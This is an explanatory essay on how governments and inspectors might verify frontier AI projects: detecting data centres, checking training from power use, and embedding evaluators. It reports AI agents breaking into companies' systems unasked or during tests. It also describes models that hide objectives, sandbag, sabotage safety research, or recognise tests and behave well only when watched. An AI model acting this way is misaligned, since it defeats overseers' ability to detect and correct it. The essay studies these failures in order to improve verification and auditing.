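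The resilience strategy depends heavily on Mazarr's expectation of gradual, uneven progress. Backups and emergency drills can limit the damage from many separate attacks, but they would do little against a superintelligence that escaped human control or a weapon that disarmed a country in a day. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a recursion could produce either, resilience would not replace stopping the project. Mazarr replies that such a sudden change is unlikely, but he accepts that a state expecting one might still be tempted to attack.

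His plan could also make it harder for rivals to identify dangerous projects. To protect American AI from a first strike, he suggests hiding and dispersing parts of its infrastructure and hardening what remains in view. Chinese analysts would then have fewer large buildings to watch, and they might not be able to tell whether a company had dispersed its chips to survive an attack or to hide a recursion.

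## The case for making developers show that their projects are safe

Mazarr's resilience strategy would let a government get by without knowing which projects are dangerous. Another option is to make developers show that their projects are safe. Drug regulation already works this way. A company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove harm. Under a similar rule for AI, an analyst could ask Greywater's owners for proof of safety instead of guessing from its roof and substation. If they refused to let anyone examine the project, she would treat the refusal as the warning sign.

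### Telling careful developers from careless ones

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared the underlying problem to a race across a minefield in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). Each developer hopes to cross first, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine, and a single mine can endanger them all. If the cautious developers stop, the incautious ones will overtake them.

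Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers will together be strong enough to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. The cautious developers may need powerful AI of their own to do this, so they have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause a disaster themselves.

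An incautious developer has to be found before it can be contained, so Karnofsky also wants monitoring that would identify developers who are about to cause a disaster. Arnold and the RAND researchers have explained why that is hard to do from outside. Asking developers doesn't help much either, because every developer will claim to be cautious, and many publish safety frameworks to support the claim. Proof of safety is useful only if a careless developer would struggle to produce it.

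There also has to be a rule for developers who provide no proof. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors might never catch a violation directly, because the violator may refuse to cooperate. They suggest that the other parties could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### What companies have offered

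In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cited the attack two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models.

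Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself without waiting for its competitors. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great idea and wrote "we will do the same". An evaluator with that much access to Greywater could see whether AI systems were designing their own successors.

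Also in September, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to write them since the early 1990s, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The regulator looks for flaws in them.

An oil company can describe its platform in detail before anyone works on it, but Greywater's owners would have to write about a model that didn't exist yet. Their argument would probably have to rest on precautions, such as how they would isolate the model, how often they would test it during training, and what result would make them stop.

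On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord is a single page and voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. It does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while facing very different amounts of scrutiny.

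### What they had done by December 2026

Anthropic came closest to its promise. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but can't veto METR's findings. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

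Anthropic's other evaluators get much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, will have six people there for four months. They will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

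- training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls;
- strong tests do not provoke them into it;
- they have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

If all four held up, they would make a fair part of a safety case.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success). That run was already under way or finished, so METR's work can't serve as a safety case made before training began. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

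OpenAI's terms are considerably more restrictive than Anthropic's. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and isn't on a pre-approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticizes both restrictions in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, and that OpenAI concedes METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

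Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. He may have a grievance, but the published terms support his accusation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening but thinks they plainly fall short of the pledge, which seems right.

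Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. That term is stronger than it looks, because readers would know that OpenAI had withheld something, even if they didn't know what.

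Neither company has handed over the choice of examiner, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that refuses to be thorough. According to The Decoder, Amodei had already called in June for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would place the burden of proof much more firmly on developers, because a company that failed to convince the agency would lose its product.

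### Why silence could count as evidence

Even without a law requiring it, developers might have a reason to disclose how safe their projects are. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers can learn as much from a seller's silence as from an answer. They assumed that the seller knows how good a product is, can prove it to buyers for free, and may stay silent but can't get away with lying.

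Suppose a government is watching four AI developers. It knows that their projects have a 2%, 10%, 30% and 70% chance of being dangerous, but not which figure belongs to which project. Each developer knows its own figure and wants to look as safe as it can. If they all stay silent, the government estimates each project's chance of being dangerous at the average, 28%.

The 2% and 10% developers can improve on that by disclosing their files, so they do. The government now knows that the two undisclosed projects are the 30% and 70% ones, and it puts each at 50%. The 30% developer then discloses too. Only the 70% developer has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the government can identify it without seeing its files.

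So voluntary evaluations could, in principle, expose a dangerous company that never let evaluators in. A few safe companies would be enough to start the process, which is one reason Anthropic's decision to go first matters. But this works only if disclosure is free, the government believes what developers disclose, and it knows that each developer has something to disclose.

### Why an innocent developer might stay silent

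Now suppose Greywater is the 10% project and has a new training method that rivals would copy if an evaluator leaked it. Its owners won't take that risk under any circumstances. The 2% and 30% developers still disclose. The government knows that one of the two silent developers is merely secretive, but it can't tell which, so it puts both at 40%.

Greywater now looks more dangerous than the 30% project, although it is much safer. The 70% project looks much safer than it is. A government that sabotaged every project with an estimated risk above 35% would sabotage Greywater by mistake. If it raised the threshold to 50%, it would leave the 70% project alone.

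Companies can have innocent reasons for secrecy. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic also worries that some safety information would help malicious users. Some of this information could matter to the assessment. According to CNA's account of past disputes, what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Governments can have innocent reasons for evasion too. Iraq concealed a good deal from inspectors before 2003 although it no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

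Better tools could reduce how much developers have to reveal. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check what a data centre's chips have been doing without giving inspectors the model, its data or its code. For example, trusted devices could record the traffic between chips and report only whether it matched the declared work. If Greywater's owners could prove their case this way, refusing to do so would be much more suspicious. Many of these devices don't exist yet, though, and nobody has stress-tested the whole arrangement.

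A rule that punished developers only for hiding bad test results would give them a reason not to test, since a developer that has never run a test has no bad results to hide. The rule would also have to specify which tests developers must run.

The tests also wouldn't help if a developer ran them all and came to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the 2% developer sincerely believes its figure, but the real chance is 70%. It would disclose first, and the government would rank the most dangerous project as the safest. Even a company that favours scrutiny can be surprised. Anthropic's models, for example, broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Prothom Alo notes.

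In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint, that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, Anthropic could disclose everything it knows and still mislead everyone. Outside evaluators might catch the mistake, but only if their methods can detect misalignment that the company's own methods missed.

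### Whether a hostile state would answer

The scheme works best when harmless projects rarely refuse inspection. Suppose 10% of projects are dangerous and all of those refuse. If 10% of harmless projects also refuse, a project that refuses has about a 53% chance of being dangerous. If 90% of harmless projects refuse, that chance is only about 11%.

The second case probably describes hostile states better. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese officials sit in Anthropic's offices, even if it thought Anthropic was safe, and China would be just as unwilling to admit American officials to its own developers. Each would also doubt evidence the other volunteered. A favourable report from METR, an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose, might reassure American regulators but do little to reassure China. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments in the last of his three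 steps, and says the West should attempt it "to the extent this is possible".

A treaty could make refusals more telling, because states would have agreed to inspections beforehand. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so it offers little evidence about how a hostile state would respond to such a demand.

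The requirement to show safety is harder to apply to a secret project, because a government can count Greywater's silence against it only if the government knows Greywater exists. Scher expects some violators to be covert state projects with hidden data centres. His methods for finding them, such as interviews and sting operations, again require outsiders to prove the danger.

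## How much of an AI project's scale can be seen from outside

A government can't ask Greywater's owners for proof of safety until it knows Greywater exists. At 140 megawatts, Greywater would be easy to find, but smaller sites are harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre could be before each method inspectors might use would fail to find it. They think inspectors can find most sites down to about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, if the owners aren't trying to hide them.

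### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside, where satellites can photograph it. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but it would fit into about 2,000 square metres, and small buildings rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

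Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure rests on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

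Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its power use stays high and flat, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But the analyst needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state would refuse, and many other businesses also run around the clock.

| Site size | Power | Cooling equipment | Similar electricity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
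| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of mid-sized businesses |

A site in the middle row could still matter. A thousand H100s running for ninety days at 35% of their top speed would perform about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than MIRI's draft treaty allows in a single training run.

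The 10-megawatt line also corresponds to more computing power as chips improve, because satellites detect the effects of heat rather than computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. On that trend, chips four years newer than the H100 would do about 6.5 times as much work for the same power, and a 10-megawatt site full of them would have the computing power of 65,000 H100s. Inspectors who thought they could find anything above 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore miss sites several times that size.

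Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. If owners are hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the top of that range to be difficult to conceal. They say it is very uncertain what concealment could achieve and that it needs more research.

### Following the chips

Analysts can also start from chip sales. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers.

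Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace most of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, and it is enough chips to fill ten Greywaters. The largest secret cluster is probably much smaller, since one owner is unlikely to have collected all the missing chips.

Analysts can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has matched only about 15% of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for very large sites. An analyst might know that a company owns 300,000 chips but be able to locate only a third of them.

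New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would only have to find the chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would keep working even if much smaller sites began to matter, though a violator who needs only a few hundred chips can divert them more easily than one who needs 100,000.

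Public announcements help outsiders judge the scale of the biggest projects. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources might help detect a loss of control over AI, a geospatial intelligence specialist said that analysts can track the largest data centres through commercial satellite images and news of chip purchases.

Financial records can also give clues to a project's scale. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's spending makes sense. For example, an auditor should be suspicious if an AI company said it had used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. A company could forge its accounts, but it would need its finance staff to keep quiet.

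### The people who would know

Large AI projects involve many people. By Baker and colleagues' count, developers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4 (not including the Microsoft staff who worked on its infrastructure), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret site would also need builders, electricians, suppliers and people to pay the bills.

Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one of them does is

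$$1 - 0.995^{287} \approx 0.76.$$

With thirty people, the chance that someone blows the whistle falls to about 14%. The real figure could be lower, because a government running a secret project would choose staff who were unlikely to talk. Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes are simple and ready to use, but nobody can be sure how well they would work against a determined state.

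To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send all their relevant employees to an office the inspectors control, so that a visit there wouldn't identify anyone as an informer. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests extending the draft treaty's offer of asylum to a whistleblower's family.

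Intelligence agencies can investigate a project without its permission, and Scher expects them and whistleblowers to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors. But Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than a weapons programme, since chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint.

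Intercepting a site's internet traffic would probably reveal little about training, because the distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic in and out as modest and intermittent. Automatic systems for spotting suspicious behaviour on computers also have a poor record. An AI security engineer who had worked on them told the interviewers for *Signals in the Noise* that "we never really succeeded at that".

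Methods that depend on people will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and building maintenance staff. An electrician at Greywater might know how much power the site uses, but probably wouldn't know what the chips were doing.

### Telling what a known site is doing

Once inspectors have found Greywater, they need to know whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to work this out from the site's electricity use.

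When thousands of chips train a model together, they all alternate between calculating and pausing to share their results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use also fluctuates at a site that answers customers' questions, but it has no steady rhythm because the mixture of requests changes constantly.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for instance when an overheating chip slows all the others. A simple test that looks for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of simulated training runs with no drift, 59% with a little and 23% with more. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

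The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, because at one reading a second the technique caught only 33% of runs. Utility billing records are usually far coarser than that, so an analyst might be able to use them to find a site but not to work out what it was doing.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways an owner might disguise training, at 46 settings. The technique still caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but a frontier training run lasts weeks or months and the meter keeps recording. Over a simulated day, the technique caught 87% of the runs disguised this way.

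Watching for longer makes false alarms a bigger problem. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, since a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues instead added up the evidence from all the recordings and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for an innocent site. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity.

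The test failed to detect about 13% of the best-disguised runs within a day, and nearly all of those would probably have escaped detection however long it ran. But in a small experiment, the owner of a disguised run needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. If the 93% figure held for Greywater, its ninety-day run would take about 174 days, giving a rival almost three extra months to notice it in other ways.

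These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data, and nobody has tried the technique on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues took their simulation of training from earlier work based on published measurements, but they built the simulation of ordinary use themselves and haven't checked it against real records. They tested only the disguises they thought of, and measured how much these hinder training on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

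The technique detects a regular rhythm, which activities other than training can also have. A company that processes a large batch of documents overnight might set off the alarm without training anything. An alarm also wouldn't show how big a training run was, so if Greywater's owners were allowed to fine-tune their models, inspectors might not be able to tell permitted work from a forbidden run. If the meter showed no training, the chips could still be serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers.

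The method also assumes that the inspectors own the meter and that Greywater's owners can't tamper with it. A friendly government or a treaty body might get one installed, but a rival planning sabotage almost certainly wouldn't.

### Putting the methods together

None of these methods is reliable alone, but a site that escapes one may not escape another. Suppose a government is looking for a hidden site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To use made-up figures, satellite images have a 60% chance of revealing it, electricity records 40%, chip sales 50% and human sources 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is

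$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7) \approx 0.92.$$

The government would also get more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5% of ordinary buildings, about 185 out of every 1,000 would get at least one flag. Ignoring buildings with fewer than two flags would reduce this to about 14 per 1,000, but it would also lower the chance of finding the hidden site from 92% to 61%. A sensible compromise might be to look more closely at buildings with one flag and ask for an inspection only after a second.

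The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the four methods succeed or fail independently. Sometimes evading one method makes another more likely to work. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a site from satellites is likely to require extra contractors, any of whom might talk. But a state with very good security might defeat all four methods at once. If a quarter of hidden sites belonged to such states, the overall chance of detection would fall from 92% to about 69%, and adding more methods of the same kind could not raise it above 75%.

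Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks on large AI projects. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check everything, so the others could still work if one failed. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and financial audits only as supplements, because they think a violator could clearly get around them.

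They also explain why a set of checks can be much weaker than most of its parts. Inspectors have to make sure that

- owners describe their computing accurately;
- the work they describe follows the rules;
- known sites do no undeclared work;
- there are no hidden sites.

A violator needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three kinds but only a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, the violator will build a hidden site, and the whole system will be about 50% effective. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous projects come to need less computation, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

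Of the 28 ways Scher lists to verify restrictions on AI research, 17 apply to organisations or chips that inspectors already know about, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Only eight deal with secret projects. One of the eight is for world leaders to declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, which Scher admits isn't really verification. Another is lie detection, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable for screening people.

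A rival acting without an agreement would have even fewer options, because only one of Baker and colleagues' six layers, national intelligence, is likely to work well without the target's cooperation. The rival could also use satellite images and public records, and would have to rely mostly on them if Greywater were hostile territory.

### What a chip count misses

An analyst who knew the location of every AI chip in the world still couldn't reliably rank projects by danger, because better algorithms let a developer produce an equally capable model with less computation.

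The research behind those algorithms can take very little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, who looked at the new techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around $10^{21}$ FLOP in total. Greywater could do that much work in half a minute. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

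Researchers who want to push the frontier usually need bigger experiments, which are easier to notice. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important techniques make much less difference at small scale. Scher expects this to offer less protection as AI systems do more of the research, since a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts. It might not need many chips to get started, either. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen processors in a standard configuration, and at seventy-two or more for some designs.

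The best-known surprise was R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which had apparently cost only $6 million to train. That figure came from the company's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. According to the report, V3's final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.6 million. The report notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

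In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning its V3 model into R1 at $294,000. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent well over a billion dollars on servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that estimate. If it is roughly right, R1 came from a well-equipped company that had become unusually efficient, and the idea that a tiny budget had matched Silicon Valley was mostly a misunderstanding.

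An analyst relying on satellites could easily have missed V3's training run. Its 2,048 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, would have drawn around 3 megawatts, slightly less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Greywater could have done the same work in a little over a day. However, DeepSeek had published the model, the number of chips and the training time in December 2024, nearly four weeks before R1 came out, so nobody needed a satellite to learn about V3.

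## Why alignment is harder to observe than scale

An analyst could find Greywater, count its chips and work out from its power use that they trained a new model, and still not know whether the model is aligned. Heat and power use reveal a large project, but nothing outside the building shows whether its model is aligned. That depends on what the model would do in situations it may not have met yet, such as controlling the company's servers when nobody was watching.

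An analyst who finds nothing wrong in a year of the model's conversations with customers can't tell from them which of three explanations is true. The model may have the goals its developers intended. It may have other goals that never conflicted with answering questions about refunds. Or it may have other goals and understand that developers retrain or withdraw models that misbehave, which gives it a reason to behave until it no longer has to.

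Deception also takes fewer resources for a model than for the owner of a data centre. In the power-meter simulations, the best disguise nearly doubled the computation an owner needed, whereas a misaligned model gives up almost nothing by behaving well during a test.

### How much good behaviour reveals

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a claim. For the claim that a model is misaligned, it is

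$$\frac{P(\text{evidence if the model is misaligned})}{P(\text{evidence if the model is aligned})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it was equally likely whether or not the AI is misaligned. A ratio well above 1 is evidence for misalignment, and a ratio well below 1 is evidence against it. The analyst multiplies her initial odds of misalignment by the ratio to get the odds she should hold afterwards.

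Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that Greywater's model is misaligned, which is odds of 0.25. The model then behaves well in a test. An aligned model was certain to do so and a misaligned one had a 95% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95. Her new odds are $0.25 \times 0.95 \approx 0.24$, a probability of about 19%, less than one percentage point lower.

Evidence about scale can change an estimate much more. Suppose she had instead thought there was a 20% chance of a site like Greywater in a particular valley, and a clear satellite image showed only fields. If the site existed, an image might miss it one time in a hundred. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which lowers her estimate from 20% to about 0.25%.

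Running more tests helps only if a misaligned model has a new chance of failing each one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model passes a test 95% of the time while an aligned one always passes. If each test gives a misaligned model a new 5% chance of failing, 63 clean results would bring her estimate below 1%. But the 95% might instead mean that one misaligned model in twenty fails every test and the other nineteen always pass. In that case the first clean result would lower her estimate to 19%, and a thousand more would leave it there.

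Failing an alignment test is much stronger evidence than passing it. If 1% of aligned models and 5% of misaligned models fail, a failure is five times as likely from a misaligned model, and it raises the estimated probability of misalignment from 20% to 56%. If Greywater's model passes, a government's view of its alignment will be mostly the same as before the test.

### What more access adds

An inspector with more access should be able to find evidence with a better ratio. The possible levels of access run roughly as follows.

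| Access | What an inspector can do | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Read what the model has written for other people | Anyone |
| Questioning (black-box) | Choose the questions and tasks, and sometimes read the model's reasoning | Customers and outside testers |
| Parameters (white-box) | Watch and alter the model's internal workings, or train it further | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
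| Training data | Search for what the model learned from | The developer |
| The developer's records | Read code, experiments, test results and messages | The developer and, in part, embedded evaluators |

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends American standards that would give independent evaluators access at most of these levels, because evaluators currently lack the access and time for rigorous tests. Researchers test how much the extra access helps by running auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it.

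In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its answers earned rewards, and to keep that objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Anthropic then gave the same task to an AI investigator. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many raised this to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used this task while developing the investigator, so the figures may overstate its ability.

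The investigators had to work out what was wrong without a hint. Another of Anthropic's AI agents had an easier job because a researcher told it which behaviour to look for. It built a test that separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. An inspector at Greywater would have the harder job, since nobody could tell her what the model's unintended goal was, if it had one.

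AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) is a larger successor with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58% using the best questioning tool. The white-box tools did worse than the best questioning tools, and on the hardest models to audit they did worse than ordinary conversation.

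This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that white-box tools were key. The AuditBench investigator couldn't search the training data, which may explain some of the difference. It was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every one of its models was hiding something, but one result hints at the problem. With a white-box tool meant to make the models more honest, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator went looking for them.

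*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. The study was run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Investigators received five models, two of them sandbagging and three harmless. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internals, they had identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

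The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, when coin flips would have averaged two and a half. Further training brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

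Five models are far too few to give a reliable error rate, and the investigators' opponents had built the harmless models to confuse them, which most developers would have no reason to do. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a model that reasoned about its own sandbagging might be easier to catch than one trained to do it habitually.

The most recent game, from November 2026, covers the developer's own records. A researcher playing a misaligned AI carried out AI safety projects, sabotaging some of them. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, gave 25 auditors AI assistance, the complete record of the work and the chance to rerun experiments. At one cut-off, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones.

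Those two rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If an inspector began with a 20% suspicion of Greywater, a flag from such an auditor would raise it to 29%, and a clean report would lower it to 15%. Each audit lasted only 90 minutes. Pooling the three to six audits of each project roughly doubled the share of the sabotage that auditors identified, but the auditors together still missed nearly half of the planted flaws entirely.

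The auditors had expected half the records to contain sabotage. When sabotage is rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the projects auditors flagged would be sabotaged.

### Models that recognise a test

These games rely on models that researchers deliberately altered. A model that became misaligned on its own might also detect when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a misaligned model can distinguish tests from real work, it can behave well on every test. The pessimistic version of the calculation then applies, and a thousand clean results provide no more evidence than one.

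Current models can often tell when they are being tested. O'Brien reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An analyst who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the models' awareness of being tested had fallen by about four-fifths, when it had risen.

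The figures also depend on how researchers measure awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that changing which model had produced the sample of ordinary conversations could change how the tested models ranked. A way of asking that worked well on one model did little better than chance on others.

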